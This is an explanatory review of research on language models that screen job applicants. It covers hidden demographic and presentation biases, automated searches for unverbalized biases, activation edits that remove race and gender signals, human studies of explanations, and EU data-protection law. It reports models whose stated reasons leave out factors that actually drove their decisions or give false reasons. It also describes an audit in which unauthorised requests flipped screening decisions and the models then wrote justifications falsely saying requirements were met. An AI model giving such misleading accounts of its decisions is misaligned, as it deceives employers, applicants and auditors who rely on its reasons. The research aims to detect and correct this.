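A language model's explanation for choosing an applicant is hard to recognize as misleading when everything in it is true but it leaves out a factor that influenced the choice. Luo and colleagues reproduce a hiring example from earlier work by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations often cited skills and age but never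 gender.

Models also give unsound reasons in hiring tests. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, gave models pairs of résumés that described the same qualifications in different words and allowed them to choose neither. Some explanations described the candidates as equally qualified but gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The researchers noticed this while reading outputs by hand, which doesn't establish how often it happens.

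In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of language models as résumé screeners, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed the evidence for required qualifications from résumés, then asked four models to label each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals. Some edited résumés may still have hinted at the missing skill. Even so, a recruiter who relied on MiniMax-M3's checklist would often read that an applicant had shown a skill that the résumé no longer mentioned.

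Unsound explanations are easier to test for than incomplete ones. If an explanation cites three factors, an auditor can change each in turn and see whether the decision changes. But the auditor can test for an omitted factor only after thinking of it.

### Searching for the omitted factors

Arcuschin and colleagues automated that search. They look for what they call *unverbalized biases*, which are factors that shift a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Their software needs only the model's answers and works as follows:

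1. Sort the résumés into ten groups of similar documents and take three from each. A second language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might affect a decision, such as gender or a foreign language. It doesn't see the screening model's answers.
2. For each attribute, write instructions for adding it to a résumé, removing it, and recognising when an explanation cites it. Use these to produce two versions of each résumé. For gender, the software might change "He/him" to "She/her" or "Neil" to "Neila".
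3. Have another model check the pairs for accidental differences. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.
4. Run the screening model on the original résumés and drop any attribute that it cites in more than 30% of its explanations.
5. Run it on the pairs, starting with 20 résumés per group and doubling the number each round. Drop any attribute that the explanations cite in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flips.
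6. Report an attribute if the flips go mostly in one direction and the imbalance is too large to be chance.

The last step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same decision and counts the flips. Let n₊ be the number of applicants who get an interview only with the attribute added, n₋ the number who get one only with it removed, and n the number of pairs. The size of the effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

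If the attribute made no difference, a decision would be equally likely to flip in either direction. Suppose that among 1,336 pairs, 60 applicants get an interview only with a woman's name and 20 only with a man's. The woman's name then raises the interview rate by 40 out of 1,336, or 3.0 percentage points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries. Because the software tests many attributes, some would pass a 5% threshold by luck, so it divides the 5% by the number of attributes. With 100 attributes, the threshold is 0.05%. The software also stops testing an attribute early if the evidence is already overwhelming or is very unlikely to become strong enough, which saves about a third of the cost.

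In this invented example, the decision changed for 80 applicants, but the effect is only three points because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some of the changes might be random variation in the model's answers. But the effect size measures the shift for a group, so it can understate how many individuals the attribute affects.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the software by instructing Gemma 3 27B to be biased. The software found 85% of the biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly flagged none of those that the model stated openly. The component that decides whether an explanation cites an attribute agreed with human readers 84% of the time. In most of its mistakes, it counted an attribute as cited when the humans did not, so the software probably misses some factors that explanations leave out.

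### What the models left out when hiring

The hiring test used 1,336 combinations of a résumé and a job description, all for software engineering. Seven models decided whether to interview each candidate. The table gives, in percentage points, the effects that were mostly missing from the explanations. A range means that several versions of the same attribute, such as pronouns and first names, passed the test.

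| Model | Toward women | Toward names or other cues associated with Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

QwQ-32B also favoured candidates who speak Spanish, by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't ask for any language. A follow-up test suggested that this was partly an ethnic or cultural effect, not just a preference for people who speak several languages. For the other six models, the software excluded Spanish because their explanations mentioned it too often.

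A dash can mean that the explanations cited the attribute too often, that its effect was too weak to detect, or that the software didn't test it on that model, so the attribute may still have affected the decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations cite demographic details far more often than the other models' explanations do. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of them, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. This makes Grok's explanations more informative, but the underlying preference can still exist.

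The 30% threshold also misses many incomplete explanations. If a model cites gender in 40% of the cases where gender flipped the decision, the software drops gender from the list, although 60% of those explanations omitted it. The definition counts denying a factor's influence as citing it, so a model that wrote "the applicant's background is not a factor" while favouring that background would pass, despite giving a false account of its decision.

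There are also reasons for caution in the other direction. Only 67% of the effects across all the tasks have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. That is surprising for results that passed a stricter test, and may mean that the intervals don't account for the pairing. The edited résumés may also differ in more than the intended attribute. And the test used only one occupation, so we can't tell from it whether these models would favour women applying to be nurses or chief executives.

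The search is also limited to attributes that a language model proposes. Gender and race are obvious candidates, but the model might never propose one recruitment agency's standard footer, even though a screener that relied on the footer would deserve just as much distrust.

### Realistic prompts bring the gaps back

Arcuschin and colleagues used résumé data from Karvonen and Marks, who had already manually found preferences for women and Black candidates. The two studies therefore confirm each other less strongly than they would if they had used independent sets of résumés.

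Karvonen and Marks tested whether telling a model not to discriminate works. They varied the names on real résumés from information technology workers to signal race and gender, and tried four different anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

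When the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. All the gaps favoured Black candidates or women. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, which the researchers suspected was the cause, made little difference.

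Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone. An employer that tested a model with a plain prompt and then added a paragraph about its culture or high standards could therefore introduce a gap that had not appeared in its test.

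In settings where the decisions showed a clear gap by race or gender, Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of either. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in reasoning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés changed when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning contained no acknowledgment of this.

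This is good evidence that reading explanations won't reveal such a gap. However, every prompt included an instruction not to let race or gender affect the decision. The models were therefore unlikely to mention either in their explanations, whether or not they had complied, so the lack of such mentions is little evidence of compliance. A keyword search can also miss indirect references, such as praise for a candidate's work in a community organisation.

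Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained specifically for reasoning, with a similar model that wasn't. The software excluded almost the same share of attributes because the models had cited them (97.0% and 97.2%), and it found the same number of unverbalized biases in each model.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

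If a model can't be relied on to report an influence, researchers with access to its network can try to remove the influence directly. At each layer, the network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Karvonen and Marks looked for a direction in these numbers that separates one group from another, then moved every activation to the neutral point along it. They did this for race and gender at every layer:

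1. Run the network on an existing set of invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in which names or descriptions signal one group or the other. Average the activations for each group to get r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its usual spread σ, so that a few highly variable numbers don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
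3. Measure where each group's average falls along u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the network reads a real résumé, shift each activation v so that its position along u is b.

In symbols, with ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$\tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}, \qquad b = \frac{\langle r_+, u\rangle + \langle r_-, u\rangle}{2}$$

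$$v' = v - \sum_{k \in \{\text{race},\, \text{gender}\}} \bigl(\langle v, u_k\rangle - b_k\bigr)\, u_k$$

The angle brackets give the position of an activation along a direction. Suppose the two groups' averages fall at 3 and −1 on the race direction, so the midpoint is 1. An activation at 2.6 moves down by 1.6, and one at −0.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end at 1, so later calculations can no longer tell them apart by this measure, while the rest of each activation stays as it was. (With two directions, the result is exact only if they are at right angles.)

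Karvonen and Marks tried this on four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed for Mistral and Gemma 2, but fell by 1.1 points for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler method, setting the position along each direction to zero, had also worked on Mistral and Gemma 2 but severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

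If shifting activations along these directions removes most of a gap, the gap must have depended on information that the directions carry. This is more convincing because the edit worked on real résumés, even though the directions came from invented scenarios. It also worked when the résumés had no names and the only cue was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown.

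The edit doesn't prove that the directions represent only race and gender. Names can also suggest a person's age or social class, and the difference between two averages would include those associations. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and region as well as race. A name can also change individual decisions even when the gap between groups is small, because flips in opposite directions cancel out here too.

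Removing most of the influence of race doesn't establish that the explanations are now faithful. An explanation that doesn't mention race is less likely to be omitting a real influence, but it may still omit the influence of an employment gap or the layout of the résumé. The researchers also checked the explanations of commercial models, whose internals they couldn't edit, but made their edits in open models. It is plausible that a model's explanations would omit a preference and that an edit would then remove that preference, but they didn't show both in a single model.

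### Do newer models show the same gaps?

Castleman and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 12B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. When choosing between equally qualified candidates, the models generally chose white men least often. GPT-5 was an exception, with almost equal selection rates, but Claude Sonnet 4 still showed differences, so larger models weren't always more even-handed.

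Roy and colleagues tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, a mostly newer group of models. They added Indian names to résumés and compared surnames associated with the constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting. A parallel test with American surnames also showed little or no bias.

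Individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé 85 out of 100 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two qualifications, it gave the résumé 55 under Nadar and 78 under Duraisamy. Differences in the opposite direction also occurred. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so they aren't evidence of a caste effect, but an applicant with the lower score could still be disadvantaged, whatever the average.

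Newer models may still have the problem. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gaps between groups with simple prompts, and the gaps appeared only when they added realistic details. An employer needs results for its own model and prompt. A model that treats groups equally can still leave other factors out of the reasons it gives.

### Estimating a language model's weights

Researchers can calculate what affected a model's decisions by systematically varying the applicants, instead of asking the model. This is policy capturing with a language model in place of the human judge. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers that uses this model.

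They created 10,800 profiles of French software developers, covering every combination of a set of skills, experience levels, daily rates, reputations, names and other details. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, which made 172,800 pairs, and asked the model to score the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale. They averaged three runs for each pair, then fitted a weighted sum to the scores. Each weight below is the change in score relative to a strong candidate with a European man's name:

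| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on-site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

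The last two effects were not statistically significant. Because every attribute varies independently of the others, the weight for a name can't reflect the effect of another attribute, such as experience. This kind of confounding was the problem with the regressions on COMPAS scores. These weights are therefore much better evidence of what influences the score than weights fitted to ordinary applicants would be.

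The weighted sum is still a surrogate, though. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, and a more flexible model accounted for 93%, which suggests that the scoring is mostly additive. But a weighted sum can fit that well and still miss an interaction, as it did with the gap in the example model.

Hoffmann and colleagues found small effects of the same kind. An Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points when everything else about the candidate was ideal. If the candidate lacked experience, the effect of the name rose by 0.071 points, to a net advantage of 0.045. If the candidate had no reputation on the platform, the effect fell by 0.068, to a net disadvantage of 0.094. Such differences almost cancel out when averaged over all the profiles, so the overall weight for an Arabic name can be close to zero.

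The paper's conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups seems too strong, because the differences are less than a tenth of a point, while too little experience lowers the score by more than two points. These small differences could still decide a close case, and demographic characteristics mattered more when the researchers asked the model to rank candidates instead of scoring them one at a time.

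The study also shows how easily a model's own explanations get back into the analysis. Unexpectedly, asking for less money than the target lowered a candidate's score. Gemini's written reasons suggested that a low rate might indicate limited experience, and the researchers offer this as a possible interpretation. The experiment establishes that a low rate reduces the score, but the only direct evidence for why is the model's own written explanation.

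These findings apply to one model, which scored freelancers from prompts in French. A similar test with copywriters showed broadly the same pattern and a slight average difference by gender.

### The same qualifications in different words

A faithful explanation may have to include things that no recruiter would regard as a reason. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each one's résumé: an original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI prose, and one with the kind of jumbled layout that file conversion can cause. They used software to check that the facts stayed the same.

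Six small open models scored each résumé separately: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B. Chen and Xiao then compared candidates in pairs. Switching both résumés from the original to another version changed the result of 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B scored the stronger candidate higher most often, in 78.1% of the pairs with a clear difference in qualifications, but 29.6% of its comparisons still changed.

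These changes include ties that became preferences as well as switches from one candidate to the other. Some pairs were equally qualified, so a small shift in either score could change the result. The models are also much smaller than those in the other studies. Still, presentation clearly affected the scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, the jumbled layout changed 47.2% of comparisons and the wordier text changed 25.2%.

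Chen and Xiao's result implies that written reasons for a decision can be incomplete, though they didn't study such reasons. If two versions of a résumé contain the same qualifications but get different decisions because of their presentation, an explanation that cites only qualifications leaves out the effect of presentation. An applicant who takes a course in response to that explanation might have improved their chances more by changing the résumé's template.

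Roy and colleagues found that the order of the résumés and the form of the answer had similar effects. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known differences in qualifications. When their four models compared two résumés, they chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time if it came first.

Asking for a score instead of a yes or no also changed what the models responded to. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time when the prompt asked for a decision. The researchers then found the cut-off that made each model's scores best match its yes-or-no decisions. The match, averaged over shortlisted and rejected cases, was 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra but only 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.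 For a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a good explanation of the score may not explain the decision.

### When the decision changes, the reasons follow

In another part of the audit, Roy and colleagues tested whether people without the authority to change the screening rules could get a model to override its decision. Of the 2,191 attempts in the comparison, 93 reversed the decision, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem. In one case, the model had rejected an applicant for not meeting the requirements. After the request, it shortlisted the same applicant with the justification that the requirements were met, though the résumé hadn't changed.

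When the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. So the paper's general claim that decisions and justifications often diverge applies mainly to successful overrides, not ordinary screening. Roy and colleagues also say they checked whether the reasons fit the résumé and the rules, not whether the reasons reflect the model's internal calculation.

Still, the 93 cases show that a written reason offers little protection. The decision changed because someone had asked for a new one. A reviewer who read "requirements met" in the file would have no reason to look further, so Roy and colleagues recommend recording exceptions separately from assessments of the evidence.

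### Making the decision fit the reason

Most attempts to improve explanations try to make them describe the decision better. Luo and colleagues do the opposite and change the decision to fit the explanation:

1. Ask the model for an answer and an explanation.
2. Have a second model list the facts in the prompt and mark those that the explanation doesn't use.
3. Delete the unused facts.
4. Ask the first model again, in a fresh session, and keep the new answer and explanation.

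A deleted fact can't influence the new answer. If the second model works correctly and the new explanation uses the same facts as the old one, any fact the second model identified that affects the new answer must appear in the explanation. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an employer could use it with a commercial model.

Luo and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B using factual questions with a misleading hint, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". They measured the correlation between how much influence each part of the prompt had and how often the explanations cited it, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the hint helped less, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.57.

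The gains were smaller on questions about social stereotypes, which are closer to hiring. Each question describes two people who differ in a trait such as age, race or disability, and the text doesn't reveal the answer. For Gemma, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.82. For Qwen3.5-9B, it hardly changed (0.78 to 0.79), because the model cited different facts each time it answered the same question. For Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model, it rose from 0.73 to 0.80, and the explanations omitted 6 influential facts instead of 12. The uncertainty ranges overlap for all three models. The method alone doesn't address unsound reasons, but combining it with a technique that splits each question into parts reduced them for Qwen3.5-27B.

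None of these tests used résumés, where deletion has a danger. Suppose a language model follows the example formula, treats missing information as zero, and rejects the example applicant with the explanation "passed the test but has too little experience". The explanation doesn't mention the gap, so the software deletes the gap. The new score is 60, and the applicant gets an interview.

But if the first explanation had included only "too little experience", the software would have deleted the passed test as well. The score would then be 30, and the model would reject the applicant again, this time without the test result in its input. The final explanation could be complete in both cases, but the outcome would depend on whether the first explanation happened to include the test.

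## Whether explanations help recruiters and applicants

A faithful explanation doesn't help if the recruiter ignores it, and people can still be persuaded by an unfaithful one. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to compare what people do on a task with and without them.

### Wrong advice in a résumé-screening task

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments with 1,403 participants in total. Each participant played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company and judged 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria. Half of the résumés met the criteria and half did not, so each judgment could be scored as right or wrong. In each experiment, one group worked without advice, while the other participants saw a recommendation for each applicant.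 A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

In the first two experiments, it made little difference whether the advice seemed to come from a human colleague or from software called AI-Hire. In the other three, all the advice came from AI-Hire, and some participants also saw an explanation. This was either a heatmap, which coloured the words in the résumé by how much they supposedly influenced the software's advice, or a set of bars showing how fully the applicant met each criterion.

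| Participants | Explanation tested | Accuracy: no advice | Accuracy: correct advice | Accuracy: wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | None | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 242 HR employees | None | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 328 students | Heatmap, 60 seconds per résumé | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students | Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| 320 students | Bars | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

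Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points compared with no advice, while correct advice raised it by only 3 to 8. The HR employees did no better than the students. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 12.3 points and correct advice raised it by 3.2, so a tool's advice would have to be correct more than about 79% of the time to improve their accuracy overall.

Neither kind of explanation made a reliable difference. Participants who saw explanations were more accurate overall by 0.7, 0.8 and 1.7 points in the three experiments. When the advice was wrong, the odds of a correct decision with an explanation were 1.26 times the odds without one in the first heatmap experiment, 0.75 times in the second and 1.07 times in the experiment with bars. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit of several points.

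Cecil and colleagues expected the bars to help participants notice wrong advice, for example when every bar was green but the software called the applicant unsuitable. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the bars were more confident in their decisions, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the bars made errors easier to detect, which gave people the confidence to overrule the advice. This explanation fits poorly with the accuracy results, which show no clear improvement.

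AI-Hire was fictitious and the experimenters chose which advice would be wrong, so the heatmaps and bars had no underlying model to represent, faithfully or otherwise. The experiments therefore show how people respond to this kind of display, not how they respond to LIME or SHAP. Participants also knew their mistakes would harm nobody. The three experiments with explanations used students, although between a quarter and a half of them had some HR experience.

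### Overriding more often without overriding better

Schoeffer and colleagues used real models in an experiment on guessing occupations, which recruiters may need to do when they search for candidates online. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether the person described in each was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the recommendations. The second also saw highlighted words from a model that used job-related terms such as "faculty", and the third also saw highlighted words from a model that used terms associated with gender, such as "husband".

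The researchers used logistic regression for both models so that the highlighted words would be faithful. The explanations still made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, which was 59.5% without them, 56.9% with the job-related words and 58.0% with the gendered ones. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57%.

According to Gallaga's summary of the results in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the software's recommendation when the explanation highlighted gendered words than when it highlighted job-related ones, but these overrides were no more accurate. The gendered words seem to have made people distrust the model in general, which didn't help them identify its wrong recommendations.

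This indiscriminate distrust still made the errors more equal. Without explanations, the rate at which participants mistook professors for teachers was 19.3 percentage points higher for women than for men. When the explanations showed gendered words, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because participants labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not that was correct. An employer that measured only the gap would wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped reviewers correct the model's mistakes.

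Overriding more often can also make hiring worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average.

### Why a faithful explanation may not expose an error

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, describe a theoretical account of the difficulty. A list of important inputs shows people how the model decides, but to catch an error they also have to know how the decision *should* be made. Suppose a recruiter learns that the example model rejected an applicant for having a gap and less than five years' experience. If the software misread a date and there was no gap, the recruiter can check the résumé and correct the mistake. But if the gap is real,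 the recruiter can't tell from the explanation whether the rejection was a mistake.

Chen and colleagues watched 26 people think aloud while they predicted incomes or classified biographies with an AI system's help. Explanations that listed important inputs didn't improve on people's unaided decisions and led them to accept wrong predictions. When explanations instead showed two similar past cases, with both the prediction and the true answer, people outperformed both the AI system and their own unaided decisions. The sample was small and most participants had experience with machine learning, so this result is promising but preliminary.

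It would also be hard to copy in hiring. An employer could show a recruiter two similar past applicants and how the model scored them, but the employer knows how well someone did the job only if it hired them. For a rejected applicant, the most similar past cases will often be other rejected applicants, and nobody knows how well they would have done the job.

Recruiters may also fail to recognise bias that works through a proxy. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, trained loan models to favour men. One model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which could reveal gender because some were women's colleges. Charts of each input's influence helped participants notice the bias when the charts included gender, but not when they included only the university. With either model, people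 who saw the charts agreed more with its biased predictions.

Participants recognised the unfairness of the proxy and made more favourable predictions for the disadvantaged group when the researchers told them that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. Similarly, in the pool where everyone with an employment gap took parental leave, a recruiter would need to know about the leave.

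*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result from a study of parole decisions. Explanations specifically about fairness made participants' decisions fairer on several measures, with a negligible effect on overall accuracy. The researchers couldn't say why, since the explanations alone were designed to give participants no useful information.

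### What HR managers understood

The largest recent experiment on explanations with HR professionals, *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025), tested comprehension rather than decisions. The researchers showed 410 HR managers in Germany a mock-up of a real applicant-ranking dashboard. Each manager then saw a second version that added one of three things: the important features, a "what if?" counterfactual, or the general ranking criteria.

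All three additions raised the managers' average rating of the dashboard by 0.2 to 0.3 points. To test understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked the managers whether five statements about the dashboard were true, with "you can't tell" as a possible answer. Counterfactuals lowered the average score of managers with little knowledge of AI from 2.93 to 2.36 out of 5. The list of important features did not significantly change the scores of managers with low or medium knowledge, but raised the score of those with high knowledge from 1.98 to 3.35.

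That last gain is probably overstated. The managers in this group had done worse than all the others on the plain dashboard, which Kalff and Simbeck found astonishing, so some of the improvement may be a return to a normal score. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so practice could have affected the second score. And the managers rated their own knowledge of AI, which some may have overestimated. The clearer finding is that explanations can make a dashboard seem better without making it easier to understand.

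Studies of real recruitment usually test a whole system, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the explanations. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists selected using information from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists selected from résumés. But an interview provides information that a résumé doesn't. An explanation of a résumé score adds no new information about the applicant, so we can't expect it to have the same benefit.

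### What rejected applicants think is fair

Applicants see even less of the system than recruiters do. In *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a University of Graz study, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter ran an unpleasant selection process that ended in a rejection email. Half of the emails gave no reason. The others said that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, plus senior management and industry experience.

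Participants rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (fully agree). The averages were:

| Rating | AI, no explanation | AI, explanation | Human, no explanation | Human, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome was fair | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| The process was fair | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| The company treated me well | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| I would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

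The explanation raised ratings of the AI process by a third to a half of a standard deviation, a moderate effect that brought them roughly level with ratings of a human recruiter who gave no reason. The effect was smaller for the human recruiter, and the effect on the perceived fairness of the outcome was too small to distinguish from chance. Every average stayed well below the midpoint of 3, so the rejection still seemed unfair, though less so with the explanation.

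Explanations can also lower acceptance. In a hiring experiment with about 200 people, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that participants judged a decision more unfair when the system gave a discriminatory reason than when it cited the applicant's experience or gave no reason. The explanation shown accounted for a third of the variation in ratings. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar effect with explanations of real models. Participants rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered, although the recommendations were identical.

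The earlier findings that Goyal and colleagues review are just as mixed. One study compared four styles of explanation and found that none was clearly best. Another found that describing the general decision process didn't make it seem fairer, while explaining individual outcomes had mixed effects.

These findings are compatible if people are judging the reason given. A relevant qualification sounds fair and gender doesn't, whether or not the model used that factor.

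### Why a fair-sounding reason proves little

Suppose the example applicant could receive either of two rejection letters. The first says that the successful applicants had more experience. The second gives both reasons, too little experience and an employment gap. The second letter is more faithful, but the first would probably seem fairer, especially to someone who took time off to care for a child.

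The applicant would have to run the application through the model again without the gap to find out what the first letter left out, and rejected applicants can't normally do that. Malin and colleagues' participants couldn't either, because the researchers wrote the explanation themselves and there was no model to run. The jury that graded written explanations in the ChaLearn contest was in a similar position.

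Perceived fairness still matters to an employer that wants rejected applicants to apply again or speak well of it. But Malin and colleagues also recommend using their fairness scales when certifying AI systems. If a certificate depended on such ratings alone, a vendor could improve its score by replacing an accurate but unwelcome reason with a more acceptable one. An auditor would need to check the explanation against the model before asking how fair people find it.

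### What would show that explanations help

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing at least four arrangements: people working alone, people with an AI prediction, people with a prediction and reasons linked to evidence, and a system that can defer to a person or ask for more information. Without the second arrangement, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

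The advice must also contain errors that the researchers know about, and they must report accuracy separately for correct and wrong advice. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and an explanation makes recruiters follow the tool's advice in 80% of cases instead of 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy rises from 66% to 74%, but they catch 20% of the tool's errors instead of 30%.

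The main experiments on recruiters and similar decisions compare as follows:

| Study | Who saw explanations | Known errors or bias | Same advice without explanation | People working alone | Explained a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil and colleagues | Students | Yes, a quarter of the advice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | General public | Yes, 6 of 14 recommendations | Yes | No | Yes |
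| Goyal and colleagues | Online workers | Yes, a biased model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kalff and Simbeck | HR managers | No | Yes, always seen first | No | No |

None of these studies combined professional recruiters, planted errors and explanations of a working model. A vendor could run such a study by adding known mistakes, such as misread employment dates, to a real screening model and randomly assigning recruiters to see its recommendations with or without explanations. The review also recommends checking whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants than for others.

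In a comparable study of applicants, researchers would plant an error in the record that the model scores, such as an employment gap that never happened. An explanation that mentions the gap would give the applicant a chance to notice and correct it. Researchers could then count how many applicants correct the error with and without the explanation, instead of asking them whether the rejection felt fair.

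## What the law requires an employer to explain

If hiring software wrongly records a gap in an applicant's employment, the applicant can dispute it only after learning of the error. Data protection law in the European Union can give applicants that information, while applicants in the United States mostly depend on laws about background reports, privacy and discrimination. None of these laws mentions SHAP, surrogates or counterfactuals, so employers have to judge from the wording which kind of explanation is enough.

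### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. They can request it from the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how their data are processed. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

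Having a recruiter approve every rejection may not free an employer from the duty if the recruiter relies heavily on the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains how the EU's highest court treated credit scores in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 ruling. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's score for job applicants.

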